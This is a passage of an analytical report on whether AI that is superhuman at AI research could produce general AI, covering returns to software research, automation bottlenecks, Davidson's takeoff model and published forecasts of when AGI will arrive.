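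Exact checking is not always necessary, either. Yin and colleagues trained one copy of their model on ordinary conversation, with rewards from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The training never compared this copy's answers with correct ones, yet it scored 79.2 per cent on the main mathematics test, against 79.8 for the copy trained on mathematics. Transfer was much weaker in the other direction. On a test of conversation, the mathematics copy won 29.9 per cent of comparisons, against 61.2 for the conversation copy.

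On the harder AIME problems, the mathematics copy kept a small lead, scoring 14.3 per cent against 11.7. This hints that exact checking matters more near the limit of a model's ability, where a judge trained on people's preferences may no longer recognise a correct solution. The 2025 Olympiad results suggest that developers can extend this limit, because no simple program can mark a proof written in ordinary language. Neither company has fully explained how it rewarded such proofs in training.

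Mathematics and programming also have other advantages whose effects are hard to separate from those of checking. The internet contains a great deal of both, and companies pay well for code. ARC-AGI-3 lacks these advantages, since little had been written about its puzzles before they appeared and businesses don't need them, but a computer can score every attempt. The best models have improved on it rapidly, which suggests that checking matters even without much text or commercial demand, although developers have not said how much they trained their models on similar puzzles.

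Some superhuman abilities came from training on text alone. A language model knows a wider range of facts than any person, and it learns most of them before reinforcement learning begins, without needing a program to check each one. This superhuman ability is itself broad, and it is probably the one that helps most with other tasks.

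## Could an AI that is superhuman only at AI research produce general AI?

AI research differs from chess and mathematics because it produces other AI systems. A program that excelled at it could design and train a successor that was good at law or medicine, without being good at those subjects itself. It might therefore lead to AGI even if training on one task does little to improve performance on others.

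The British mathematician I. J. Good published the classic form of this argument in 1965. He wrote that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Such a machine would already be an ASI, so Good did not have to explain how a machine with one outstanding ability could acquire the rest.

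Later versions start from a narrower AI. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the programming in AI research as well as the best human programmers, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. In the scenario, it helps develop a superhuman AI researcher, which also decides what to investigate, and further research leads to ASI. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) quotes the scenario's claim that automated coding would lead within a year to systems "vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task".

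The scenario requires AI research to speed itself up and the faster research to produce broad abilities. Good assumed the speedup would happen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may not if new ideas become harder to find or if some other part of the work becomes a bottleneck.

### When progress accelerates

Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more research. Let $R$ be all the research done so far and $A$ the efficiency of the software, and suppose each doubling of $R$ yields $r$ doublings of $A$. In suitable units,

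$$A = R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = A = R^{\,r}$$

The time needed to double the total from $R_0$ to $2R_0$ is

$$T = \int_{R_0}^{2R_0} \frac{dR}{R^{\,r}} = R_0^{\,1-r}\,\frac{2^{1-r}-1}{1-r}$$

when $r$ is not exactly 1. The next doubling starts from $2R_0$, so it takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long. At $r = 1.2$ each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. At $r = 0.8$ each takes 1.15 times as long, and progress slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

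| $r$ | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for the first ten | Gain in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21 months | 10 years | 256-fold |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years | 1,024-fold |
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 2 years 11 months | 4,096-fold |

If $r$ is 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take less than four years. That is physically impossible, so the model can describe only a limited period before something else stops the growth.

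A value of $r$ below 1 doesn't prevent large improvements, either. If AGI required software 100 times as efficient as today's, it would arrive in the model after about two years at $r = 1.2$ and about seven at $r = 0.8$. Whether progress accelerates therefore affects how suddenly AGI would arrive more than whether it would arrive.

Progress can be fast without accelerating. Twice as many chips would halve every time in the table, but at $r = 0.8$ each doubling would still take longer than the last. At $r = 1.2$, the second doubling would take 5.2 months instead of six, a difference too small to distinguish from the normal variation in research progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, where self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. It adds that companies that share improvements can cross the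 threshold together even if none would cross it alone.

### Published estimates of r

Economists estimate $r$ by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the equation

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

where $E$ is research effort, $\theta$ is a constant, $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much more a larger effort achieves at any one time. The returns to research are $r = \lambda/\beta$. When AI does all the work on fixed hardware, $E$ is proportional to $A$, so the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. It rises over time only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, which means that $r$ is greater than 1.

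The best data comes from the chess program Stockfish. Its developers estimate how many Elo points each change adds, and Epoch AI converted those estimates into the extra computing time that would have given the same gain. It measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated $r$ at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.54 to 1.12.

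Nothing comparable exists for language models. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, first used the number of published papers to measure effort. They then tried a second method, based on OpenAI's spending on computing and its number of staff between 2022 and 2025. If progress is steady, $r$ equals the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. With their growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors, this comes to

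$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

The top line means that software efficiency roughly tripled each year. The line below it combines 3.7-fold growth in computing with 2.3-fold growth in staff, weighting each by its estimated share of research spending.

| Field | Estimate of $r$ | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.25 to 0.32 | Epoch AI |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | Epoch AI |
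| Language models, from OpenAI's staff and computing | about 0.96 | calculated from Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, from staff and chips across companies | about 1 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Language models, from published papers | above 1, very uncertain | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software | above 1, not statistically significant | Epoch AI |

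Software research clearly pays off better than research in the economy at large. We can conclude little else from the estimates, because they cluster around the value where predicted progress switches from slowing down to speeding up. For the last row, Epoch AI had only one efficiency growth figure for each field.

Even the direction of the errors is unclear. OpenAI's staff numbers leave out the academic research it draws on. Ho and Whitfill think that academic effort has grown more slowly than the companies' effort, so including it would raise $r$. But they also suspect that much of the apparent improvement in software comes from better training data, which an AI confined to a data centre might find harder to improve.

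Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more confident that $r$ exceeds 1. It puts the doubling time of software efficiency at about six months, halfway between estimates of eight months for training and four months for running the models. The four-month estimate also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, as Forethought acknowledges, so it probably overstates how fast the software improved.

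### Experiments and other bottlenecks

In the simple model, research consists only of thinking. In practice, AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Ho and Whitfill calculate what this could do to $r$. Suppose research effort depends on experimental computing $K$ and labour $L$ as

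$$F = K^{2/3} L^{1/3}$$

With $K$ fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effort by a factor of only $2^{1/3}$, or 1.26. The effective value of $r$ falls to a third, so an $r$ of 1.2 becomes 0.4. Each doubling of research then takes 1.5 times as long as the one before. For progress to accelerate, $r$ would have to exceed 3, which is higher than any of their central estimates.

Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If every improvement let the same chips run proportionally more experiments, $K$ would grow as fast as $L$ and the original $r$ would apply again. The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If methods that work in small models often fail in large ones, researchers have to keep testing at full size, and the largest models keep growing. Ho and Whitfill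 suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measuring how much they discover, which would test this directly. But only a few companies have enough chips to run such tests at the scale that matters most.

Training also takes time. If each training run lasts three months, a company can produce at most four successive generations a year, however fast its AI researchers think. Forethought expects more efficient software to shorten the runs, too.

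Partial automation brings a different problem. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the work fifty times faster, while people do the rest at their old speed. The whole process then goes

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/50} \approx 4.6$$

times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could make it only five times faster, because the remaining 20 per cent would take as long as before. At 95 per cent automation the gain would be 14 times, and at 99 per cent it would be 34 times. Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which are likely to be those that AI does worst. A superhuman coder that left people to choose the experiments and interpret them could therefore be extraordinarily fast at its own job and still speed up research only moderately.

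The same arithmetic applies to what the research improves. Cunningham and colleagues model two processes whose computing requirements add up, only one of which AI can make more efficient. If both start out using the same amount of computing power, the total can fall by at most half. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the easy component has little room left to improve. For instance, code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as fast.

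### What AI companies report about their own research

Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from the companies themselves or from workers' estimates of their own productivity. Every row of this table except the first uses figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| Measure | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision | under 1% in February, 26% in August | Anthropic |
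| Lines of code added per engineer per day | about 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from AI, as staff estimate it | about 4-fold | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from AI, as technical workers estimate it | 1.4-fold to 2-fold | METR |
| How often Claude made a better research decision than a human researcher | 64% in April, against 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic |
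| Share of research computing used to run coding models | 100-fold rise in six months | OpenAI |

The figures all show rapid growth, but each is a weak measure of progress. Anthropic used its own models to rate which work Claude led. More lines of code may mean that the code is longer without doing more, and a 100-fold rise can start from almost nothing. People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools slowed down experienced open-source programmers, who believed the tools had helped.

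Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, but a fourfold gain for its engineers could still be real. If AI made half of the work four times faster and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go only 1.6 times faster.

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to intervene.

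One of the few outside tests is *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* by Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Still, the agents failed at the parts of research beyond engineering, which are what distinguish a superhuman researcher from a superhuman coder.

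Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures into a rough test of whether AI research is already speeding itself up. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which one extra point has required about 15 per cent more effective computing. With returns to research of about 1, gaining that much from better software takes about 15 per cent more research effort. AI research can therefore keep speeding itself up only if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

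Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI gave researchers no benefit at the start of that period and a fourfold gain at the end, the gain per point was

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 0.09$$

or 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues consider even this too high, because they doubt the fourfold figure. A twofold gain, at the top of the range in METR's survey, would give about 4 per cent. To average 15 per cent a point, Claude would have had to make research more than nine times as productive.

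The gain per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the average is 9 per cent, the gain could have been lower than that in 2025 and be higher now. The calculation also leaves out revenue. Better models bring in money for more chips, as Anthropic's coding tools do, and this could keep progress accelerating even if software improvements alone could not.

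### Would faster research produce broader abilities?

A system can improve itself enormously without learning a wider range of tasks, as AlphaZero did at chess. AlphaZero trained on games it played against itself, and its design stayed the same. Genewein and colleagues count this as a form of recursive improvement through data. An AI that does AI research could also change the design, but it would still need a way to tell whether the new design was better at law or management.

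Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating the narrow abilities that help AI research from the broad ones that help the wider economy. Only the narrow abilities feed back into further research, so AI could keep getting better at optimising its own training while improving slowly at other jobs. They think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term, and that it would be strongest in software, mathematics and games, where a computer can easily check results.

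Reed gives reasons to doubt that the broad abilities would follow quickly. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most jobs. The internet holds plenty of writing about management, negotiation and war, but little of it records the steps people took and the results. Programming is an exception because the text is the work itself, and websites such as GitHub store huge quantities of it. Reed writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of start-up funding). He compares training a model on writing about these activities to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

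He sees support for this in how companies improve their models today. They buy practice environments for reinforcement learning. According to the supplier Mechanize, an engineer spends about a week on each one, designing it to fix a single failure. If better algorithms automatically produced broad ability, companies would have less reason to buy skills one at a time. This fits the experiments on mathematics training, in which gains carried over unevenly to other subjects.

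An automated programmer could build practice environments much faster than Mechanize's engineers, but Reed worries more about how it would score the work done in them. Even in software, where checking is comparatively easy, he notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench. An AI that relied on such graders to improve its successors might raise their scores without making them more useful. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar "evaluation problem" and consider it one of the most plausible barriers to recursive improvement.

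### Replies to the practice-data argument

One reply is that today's language models need far more examples than a person does to become competent at a new job, and automated researchers might find a way for machines to learn from as few as people do. Reed answers that learning faster from examples doesn't help where no examples exist.

Better learning can't replace contact with the real world, but it can greatly shorten the contact an AI needs. If an AI needs a million practice cases to learn a job and its users supply 1,000 a day, learning takes about two years and nine months. An AI that needs only a hundredth as many cases takes ten days. Without users, neither would learn the job. Cunningham and colleagues think AI research that produced a model able to learn efficiently while people used it would be one way narrow progress could suddenly become broad.

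Reed doubts that an isolated laboratory could develop such a model, because the laboratory would need a wide variety of real problems to compare learning methods. But laboratories can get some variety by holding back whole subjects from training and measuring how quickly a model learns them, or by inventing games with unfamiliar rules, as ARC-AGI-3 does. Genewein and colleagues cite DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which trained on a very large set of automatically generated tasks. Nobody knows whether a method that learns new games quickly would also quickly learn an office job, where the goals are vague and the results may take months to appear.

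Simulation has a similar limit. It works well when people already know the rules, as in chess or much of engineering. Reed argues that it fails where success depends on what millions of people will want, because that information doesn't exist until they make their choices, so no simulator could reliably predict which of two new products would sell better. This seems right for exact predictions, but inexact practice can still be useful. Trainee pilots learn a lot in simulators, and a model trained on what people have written about their preferences could play a plausible customer. People would still have to check its responses against those of real customers from time to time.

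The most practical reply is that AI companies already have huge numbers of users. Genewein and colleagues think these users' interactions with models could supply training data just beyond what current models can do. Tools such as Claude Code and Claude Cowork record the steps of real work, which is the kind of data that Reed finds missing. But companies can use these records only if customers agree, and the records don't always include the outcome. A marketing plan may take a year to succeed or fail, and its author may never tell the model which happened.

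Reed largely accepts this reply. He thinks superintelligence is possible but will depend on slow and expensive deployment across the economy. His argument is therefore strong against a scenario like *AI 2027*, where most progress happens inside data centres, but much weaker against one where a company automates its research while selling its models to everyone. If he is right, businesses that hold records of real work would have more influence over the pace of progress than they realise.

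His examples also set a higher standard than AGI requires. He doubts that a data centre of AI researchers could learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a Fortune 500 company, but a typical human can't do these things either. To reach AGI, today's models mainly need to bring their weakest abilities up to an ordinary human level. Automated research is well suited to improving some of these abilities. Long-term memory, for example, is largely a design problem, and a laboratory can test whether a model remembers last week's corrections without deploying it commercially. Judgement about what makes a course dull or a research result worth having is harder to test in a laboratory, because the only known measure is the opinion of experienced people.

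## How long might it take to get from some tasks to nearly all?

AI has gone from beginner to champion at a number of single tasks, and we know roughly when each advance began and ended. Nobody has yet built a system that is superhuman at nearly all tasks, so estimates of how long that will take come from models and forecasts.

### From beginner to champion at one task

AI took about 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human players at chess, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts. The first program that could play a complete game appeared in 1957, with an estimated Elo rating of 800, about the level of a human beginner. In 2006, a program called Rybka reached 2902, when the highest-rated person was Kasparov at 2851. AI Impacts doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory as the end point because winning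 one match doesn't prove that a program would have the higher rating.

By these figures, the best programs gained about 43 points a year while they were within the human range, and about 47 a year in the 14 years after they overtook the best human. The comparison is rough because the 1957 rating has no traceable source, but it doesn't suggest that progress changed pace at that point.

The series covers several other tasks.

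| Task | Beginner level | Level of the best humans | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts (checkers) | 1956 to 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft, a computer strategy game | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional) | about 21 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of the finishing dates may be too early. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), the 1994 date is based on six drawn games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he was ill. The StarCraft program beat a strong professional 5–0, but Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, warns that the comparison depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can. The date for Go is firmer because DeepMind's program beat the top-ranked player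 in May 2017, and by October a new version was winning 89 games in 100 against the May version (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*).

The three-year figure for photographs depends on results from very few people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner level at 81 per cent correct, the median score of five people who tried the task, and the expert level at one trained annotator's error rate of 5.1 per cent. Programs don't always start as beginners. The earliest program for detecting diabetic eye disease, in 1996, already caught more cases than the average specialist but raised more false alarms. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, says that programs needed around ten years to match specialists on both counts, although the dates given, 1996 and 2016,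 are twenty years apart.

General models went from beginner to expert level in mathematics faster than programs did in chess. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 got about 29 per cent of two-digit multiplications right. In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. Progress from below a schoolchild's level to research problems therefore took about six years. FrontierMath alone took 14 months, but the first models to attempt it were already far past beginner level.

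The table also leaves out every task that AI has not yet mastered, such as tidying an unfamiliar house, which researchers have spent decades trying to get robots to do. Averaging the completed cases would therefore underestimate how long a typical task takes.

Adding up the times for single tasks doesn't give the time for all of them, because a general model can improve at hundreds of tasks at once. If a thousand tasks all started together and each took ten years, the whole set would take ten years. If one of those tasks took 40 years instead, the whole set would take 40 years.

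### Davidson's model

Computers have beaten people at arithmetic since the 1940s, so if we count from the first superhuman task, the gap between some tasks and nearly all has already lasted about 80 years. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson starts later and asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that an organisation could rearrange its work to do so within a year. There must also be enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does the task now.

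He admits that the 20 per cent threshold is fairly arbitrary. At 5 per cent, a single success such as self-driving cars could mark the starting point, and at 50 per cent, AI might already have transformed the economy by then. His starting point requires AI to match professionals, not surpass the best of them, so it isn't quite the same as weakly superhuman AI.

The model treats the gap as a distance and progress as a speed. It measures both in effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model, adjusted for how efficient the software is. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 per cent of them. Effective compute grows when companies spend more on training, when chips get cheaper and when software improves. He estimated that human effort alone would multiply it by about $10^{0.5}$,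 or 3.2, a year, which gives

$$T = \frac{\log_{10} 10{,}000}{0.5} = \frac{4}{0.5} = 8 \text{ years}$$

The full model adds bottlenecks, which lengthen the time, and AI's help with research, which shortens it. If AI can do a share $x$ of research tasks, Davidson puts the increase in research output between these limits:

$$\frac{1}{1-x} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{(1-x)^3}$$

When AI does half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. A huge amount of AI work on the automated half can partly make up for the shortage of human work on the rest, for a total increase of up to eightfold. At 80 per cent automation, output rises by a factor of between 5 and 125. The lower figure matches the earlier calculation in which the tasks left to people limited output. The upper figure depends on Davidson's guess about how well extra work on one task can replace work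 on another, and he describes the evidence for it as only weakly relevant.

| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple division, human effort only | 8 |
| Full model, human effort only | 12 |
| Full model, with AI helping research | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied inputs | 2.9 |

The last step shortens the estimate partly because Davidson excluded runs which implied that AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy. That removed many of the largest gaps and lowered the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. The runs also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

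A tenth of the runs took less than ten months, and another tenth took more than 12 years. After allowing for what the model leaves out, Davidson himself gave a median of three years, with a 10 per cent chance of more than 20. He expected AI to go from professional level at every cognitive task to far above it in less than another year, because so many AI systems would be available to do research on the next version.

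Researchers call such periods "takeoffs", but they don't all measure the same one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that Bostrom measured from human-level AI to superintelligence, and called minutes to days fast and decades to centuries slow. Davidson focuses mainly on the period before human-level AI. Smooth progress can also be quick, and Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares his forecast to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but steep.

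### How well has the model held up?

The 10,000-fold gap is the most doubtful input. Davidson based it partly on the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which took about 300 times as much computing to train, and guessed that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap. He also used the link between brain size and IQ, which suggests a gap of only about 100-fold. But Davidson acknowledges in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* that comparisons of brains treat intelligence as a single scale. An AI with an uneven profile could reach 20 per cent early because of a few great advantages and still be far from 100 per cent.

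The model does not separately represent training data or practice environments, which Reed considers the main obstacle to broad ability. It also leaves out delays in putting AI to use and assumes that abilities improve steadily as research continues. Trent Kannegieter, who reviewed the report and presented his criticisms to Davidson, gave five arguments for longer timelines.

Later evidence on software, by contrast, suggests a shorter time. Davidson assumed that software efficiency would double roughly every 2.2 years once investors saw how valuable AI was, and called a slow rate the conservative choice. In Ho and Whitfill's more recent figures, it triples every year. At that rate, the simple division gives slightly under five years instead of eight, before any help from AI. Davidson also ran the model with much lower requirements for training AGI, which reduced the median from 2.9 years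 to 1.7.

Nobody can say for certain whether AI has reached Davidson's starting point, the ability to do 20 per cent of cognitive work. He valued that work at about $10 trillion a year. Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year in October 2026, less than 1 per cent of that. But sales measure what customers have bought so far, while his definition concerns what AI could do if organisations spent a year adapting to it. If Narayanan is right about adoption, the two could differ enormously.

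The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a newer model built on the same feedback between AI and AI research. It covers the period from the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the model's estimate for this period as a year and a half at full speed. The period is closer than Davidson's measure to the gap between weakly superhuman AI and ASI, because it starts with one outstanding skill. Full speed means that no regulation intervenes and, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), that a company uses half its computing power to improve its models and 5 per cent for safety. A real company may well go slower, since OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026.

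### What each forecast asks

Metaculus, which combines predictions from the public, has separate questions for "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". Both require a single system to pass four tests.

Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* sets out the easier tests, which a typical college-educated person could pass. The system must win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, an old contest for imitating a human in text conversation. It must score at least 90 per cent on sentences whose meaning depends on common sense, and score in the top quarter of students on the SAT mathematics exam, working from pictures of the pages. It must also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play.

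The tests for the first general AI system are much harder. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the betting site Manifold, lists four. One is a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose the system as a machine and may send it pictures and sound. The others are expert questions in dozens of subjects, programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and assembling a complicated model car with robotic hands.

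A collection of specialised programs would not qualify for either. In his public notes, the software designer Andy Matuschak quotes the rule that the system must not be "simply cobbled together" from parts specialised for the tests. The system must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for instance, or report its progress on the car. A patchwork AGI like the one Tomašev and colleagues describe might not qualify even if it could do most human work.

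Forecasts for the easier question partly depend on when people expect somebody to run the tests. Language models passed the SAT requirement years ago, and the Loebner contest last took place in 2019. On 26 October 2026, the middle half of the forecast dates for weakly general AI began at 23 September, a month earlier, so some forecasters presumably thought a system had already met the conditions without anyone confirming it.

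Two surveys asked experts instead. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asked separately when they could do the same for every occupation.

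| Forecast | When made | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, every task | late 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, every occupation | late 2023 | 2116 |

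The Forecasting Research Institute's dates of 2047 and 2050 assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80 per cent. Without that assumption, the year by which AGI has an even chance of arriving would be later. The Institute has also said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The two median dates in the AI Impacts survey are 69 years apart, which is hard to reconcile. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation. The wording of the questions evidently affected the answers a great deal, so either date is weak evidence. Both questions also include physical work, which this report's definition of AGI does not.

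Forecasting sites can give different dates even when they use the same test. Manifold has shown an expected date of 2036 for the first general AI system, years later than the date on Metaculus. Part of the reason is that an expected date is an average, and a few predictions for the distant future can make an average years later while barely changing a median. Manifold's question also had only a handful of traders.

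### Why subtracting the dates goes wrong

It is tempting to subtract one Metaculus date from the other and conclude that the gap is about three years and two months. But a difference between medians is not the median difference. Imagine three equally likely futures:

| Future | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| B | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| C | 2035 | 2036 | 1 year |
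| Median of the column | 2028 | 2036 | 1 year |

The median dates are eight years apart, but the gap is one year in two of the three futures. The median date for weakly general AI comes from future B and the median date for general AI comes from future C, so subtracting them combines dates from two different futures. The difference between the average dates does equal the average gap, which is 4.7 years here.

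Metaculus avoids the problem in a third question by asking directly how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. The median in October 2026 was 28.1 months, with the middle half of the forecasts between 8 months and nearly ten years. Adding 28 months to the median date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system, even though that system should be easier to build than a superintelligence. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because adding medians doesn't reliably give the median of the total either, but the third question also had far fewer forecasters, 357 compared with about 1,900 for the one on general AI.

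The forecasts also change quickly. In November 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median forecast of November 2027, and the harder question had a median of June 2033. By June 2026, the dates were June 2028 and February 2033. The harder question's date then moved more than two years earlier in four months. Forecasts that change this quickly are better treated as a summary of current opinion than as a measurement of the gap.

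### Why the last tasks might take longest

Davidson lists features that make a task suitable for AI: plenty of training data, answers that are easy to check, short time spans and mistakes that do little harm. As AI masters these tasks, the ones that remain will tend to have the opposite features.

Rare situations can slow the move from some tasks to nearly all. A self-driving car crossed 132 miles of desert in 2005, but Waymo didn't offer the public rides without a safety driver until 2020, and then only in part of Phoenix. Most driving is routine, and the hard part is handling things that seldom happen. If a system needs 100 examples of a situation that occurs once in 100,000 trips, its developers must collect data from about ten million trips or find a way to simulate the situation.

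Physical work could take much longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works through an example in which machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Moravec's paradox is the usual name for the pattern that LeCun and his co-authors illustrated with walking and chess. The two dates imply that physical work needs about ten million times as much computing. With computing growing at a continuous rate of 0.2 a year, as the example assumes, the wait between them is

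$$\frac{\ln(10^7)}{0.2} \approx 81 \text{ years}$$

The wait depends as much on the growth rate as on the difficulty. The computing used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes. At that pace, the same gap would take under 12 years to close. The world's total supply of chips can't keep doubling that quickly for that long, so if the assumed ten-million-fold gap is right, the wait would probably fall between the two estimates.

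*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) applies the same reasoning to all cognitive work, dividing it into very small tasks and ranking them by the computing they need. AI automates the tasks in that order as computing grows, so the length of the transition depends on how much their computing needs vary. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that automation would be slow only if some tasks were easy and others many orders of magnitude harder. It considers a delay of 80 years implausible and puts the slowest likely transition at 30 to 40 years.

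Automating most tasks may also speed up the automation of the rest. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which would raise the reward for automating them. Davidson now thinks that AI able to do the first 90 per cent of tasks would speed up research and attract so much investment that the rest would follow fairly soon, though he used to worry that the final 10 per cent would limit AI's effect. This argument is more convincing for tasks that need more computing or better software than for tasks that depend on slow events, since even heavy investment would not let anyone find out within a week whether a ten-year business plan was sound.

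### Why they might fall together

AI systems could instead fail at the remaining tasks for the same reason. The most obvious candidate is a lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. Continual learning requires long-term memory, which GPT-4 and GPT-5 lacked.

Suppose AI can do 60 of 100 kinds of office job. If each of the other 40 needs its own solution and developers find five a year, it will take eight years to cover them all. But if the only obstacle in 30 of them is that the model doesn't retain corrections from the previous week, one advance in memory would raise the total from 60 to 90 at once.

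Progress would look slower than it was if jobs had two obstacles. If those 30 jobs also required better judgement about what is worth doing, solving the memory problem would leave the total at 60, and critics might reasonably say that memory had never been the obstacle. A later improvement in judgement would then get the credit for all 30. This is realistic because Mollick and METR both found poor judgement in the models of late 2026.

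Researchers could test whether the jobs a model fails at share an obstacle before anyone removes it. They could give the model a human assistant who records every correction and supplies the relevant ones when they are needed, but gives no other help. If the model then succeeded at most of the jobs it had been failing, memory would be the shared obstacle, while success at only a few would mean the rest had other obstacles. A second assistant, who only chooses between the model's ideas, would test judgement in the same way, and using both assistants together would show which jobs need both kinds of help.

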